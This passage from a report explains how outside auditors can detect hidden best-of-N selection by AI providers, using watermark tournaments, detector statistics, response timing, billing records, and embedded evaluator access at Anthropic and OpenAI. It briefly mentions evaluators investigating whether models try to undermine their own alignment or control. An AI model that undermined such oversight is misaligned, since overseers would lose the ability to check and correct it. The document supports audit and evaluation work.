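Most of the experiments used a 30-round tournament, which corresponds to 2^30 (about a billion) candidates per token. A real system can calculate the result without drawing every candidate. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the tournament increased the time per token from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds, or 0.57%.

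Evidence of selection doesn't grow in proportion to the number of candidates, even when there are a billion. Each round reduces the uncertainty about the next token, so later rounds add less and less evidence, and a token that was certain from the start adds none.

With two candidates in each match, the tournament leaves the average probability of every token unchanged, so it shouldn't affect quality. Dathathri and colleagues checked this on about 20 million responses from Google's chatbot Gemini, some with the watermark and some without. The rates of positive and negative feedback differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within what chance would produce. Human raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions had no significant preference. Google then put the watermark into Gemini.

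An auditor who ranked Gemini's answers by a reward model would therefore estimate N at about 1 for this watermark, even though it nominally selects each token from a billion candidates. With the watermark's key, the auditor could clearly detect the selection.

Because the null distribution is known, the detector's false-alarm rate can be calculated. Without a watermark, the scores behave like fair coin flips. With 200 tokens and 30 rounds, the average of the 6,000 scores should be 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0065. An average of 0.52 or higher would then occur about once in 1,000 unwatermarked texts. *TextSeal* (2026) uses this kind of calculation instead of a trained classifier in its comparison with SynthID-Text, because a false alarm could mean wrongly accusing someone of passing off AI text as their own. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025)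 also uses the plain average. It leaves out a weighted version that performs about as well, because that version's null distribution has no simple formula.

SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the Gumbel-max watermark in text of the same length, especially when the model had little choice of tokens. Paraphrasing weakens both, and neither can identify text from a provider who doesn't use a watermark.

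### Evidence from time and bills

An auditor can sometimes learn about N without scoring any answers. Generating more candidates uses more computation, which may increase the service's response time or price.

Response time can sometimes put an upper limit on the amount of selection. A system that compares complete answers can't show any of the winner until the candidates are finished. If a long answer begins to appear within a fraction of a second, the provider probably didn't choose it from several complete ones. A long delay is much weaker evidence of selection, because many models now reason at length before answering.

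If the provider generates N candidates at the same time and waits for all of them, the delay is the longest of N generation times, so it follows F(x)^N as well, where F is now the distribution of times for single answers. An auditor could in principle estimate N from delays without having to guess which "score" to use, but the delay also depends on the hardware and the service's load, and the provider can abandon slow candidates.

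*StarOR* (2026) measured both time and computation. It used best-of-N sampling to turn written problems into optimization programs, running the candidates in parallel.

| N | Tokens per problem | Time per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,600 | 37 seconds | 12.5% |
| 8 | 36,100 | 63 seconds | 20.3% |
| 32 | 141,800 | 104 seconds | 24.9% |

The number of tokens is almost exactly proportional to N, while a 16-fold increase in N less than triples the time. An auditor could therefore estimate N far better from a complete record of tokens than from timing.

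Customers rarely get such a record. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that commercial services often charge for intermediate steps they hide, and calls for audits of hidden tokens, API calls and uses of other models. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted third party check the number of hidden reasoning tokens and whether they contain real reasoning. Its method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates the amount of hidden reasoning from the prompt and answer alone.

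These methods are designed to detect providers who charge for work they didn't do. A provider hiding its selection has done the work and may be absorbing the cost, in which case the extra work won't appear on the bill. Even an accurate bill can be ambiguous. *Predictive Auditing* reports that hidden reasoning accounts for over 90% of tokens in many leading models, so a bill for ten times as many tokens as the customer can see could mean ten candidates or one answer with a lot of hidden reasoning.

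### Disclosure and access for outside evaluators

The simplest solution is for the provider, which already knows N, to publish it. Developers have sometimes described their sampling openly. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, generated programs on a very large scale, then filtered and grouped them to get a small set of submissions. A useful disclosure for a commercial service would include N, the score used for selection, and whether N varies between customers or kinds of request. An auditor could then test the stated N with a few dozen queries instead of searching for an unknown one.

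Alternatively, a company can let outsiders inspect the system from the inside. Until recently, even well-known evaluators had limited access. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning and a version without some of its safeguards, but METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and its report needed OpenAI's approval.

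In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports.

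OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control. Their access is limited to agreed areas, but they may explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations.

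OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the projects and the choice of evaluators.

Apollo's and Transluce's projects concern alignment, and their stated aims don't include counting the candidates behind ordinary answers, but the count could still matter to them. If an internal evaluation scores the best of several answers and the public service doesn't select, or the reverse, the evaluation won't accurately measure how the deployed system behaves. Someone with access to the serving code could check for such a mismatch in an afternoon, if the agreed scope includes that code.

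Inside access also ends, after six weeks in one case and four months in the other, and a provider can change N the next day. Later outside audits would be much easier if an evaluator had recorded the true N and the score used for selection before leaving. Anyone with that score and suitable reference samples could detect a switch from single draws to best-of-2 with about 24 ordinary queries.
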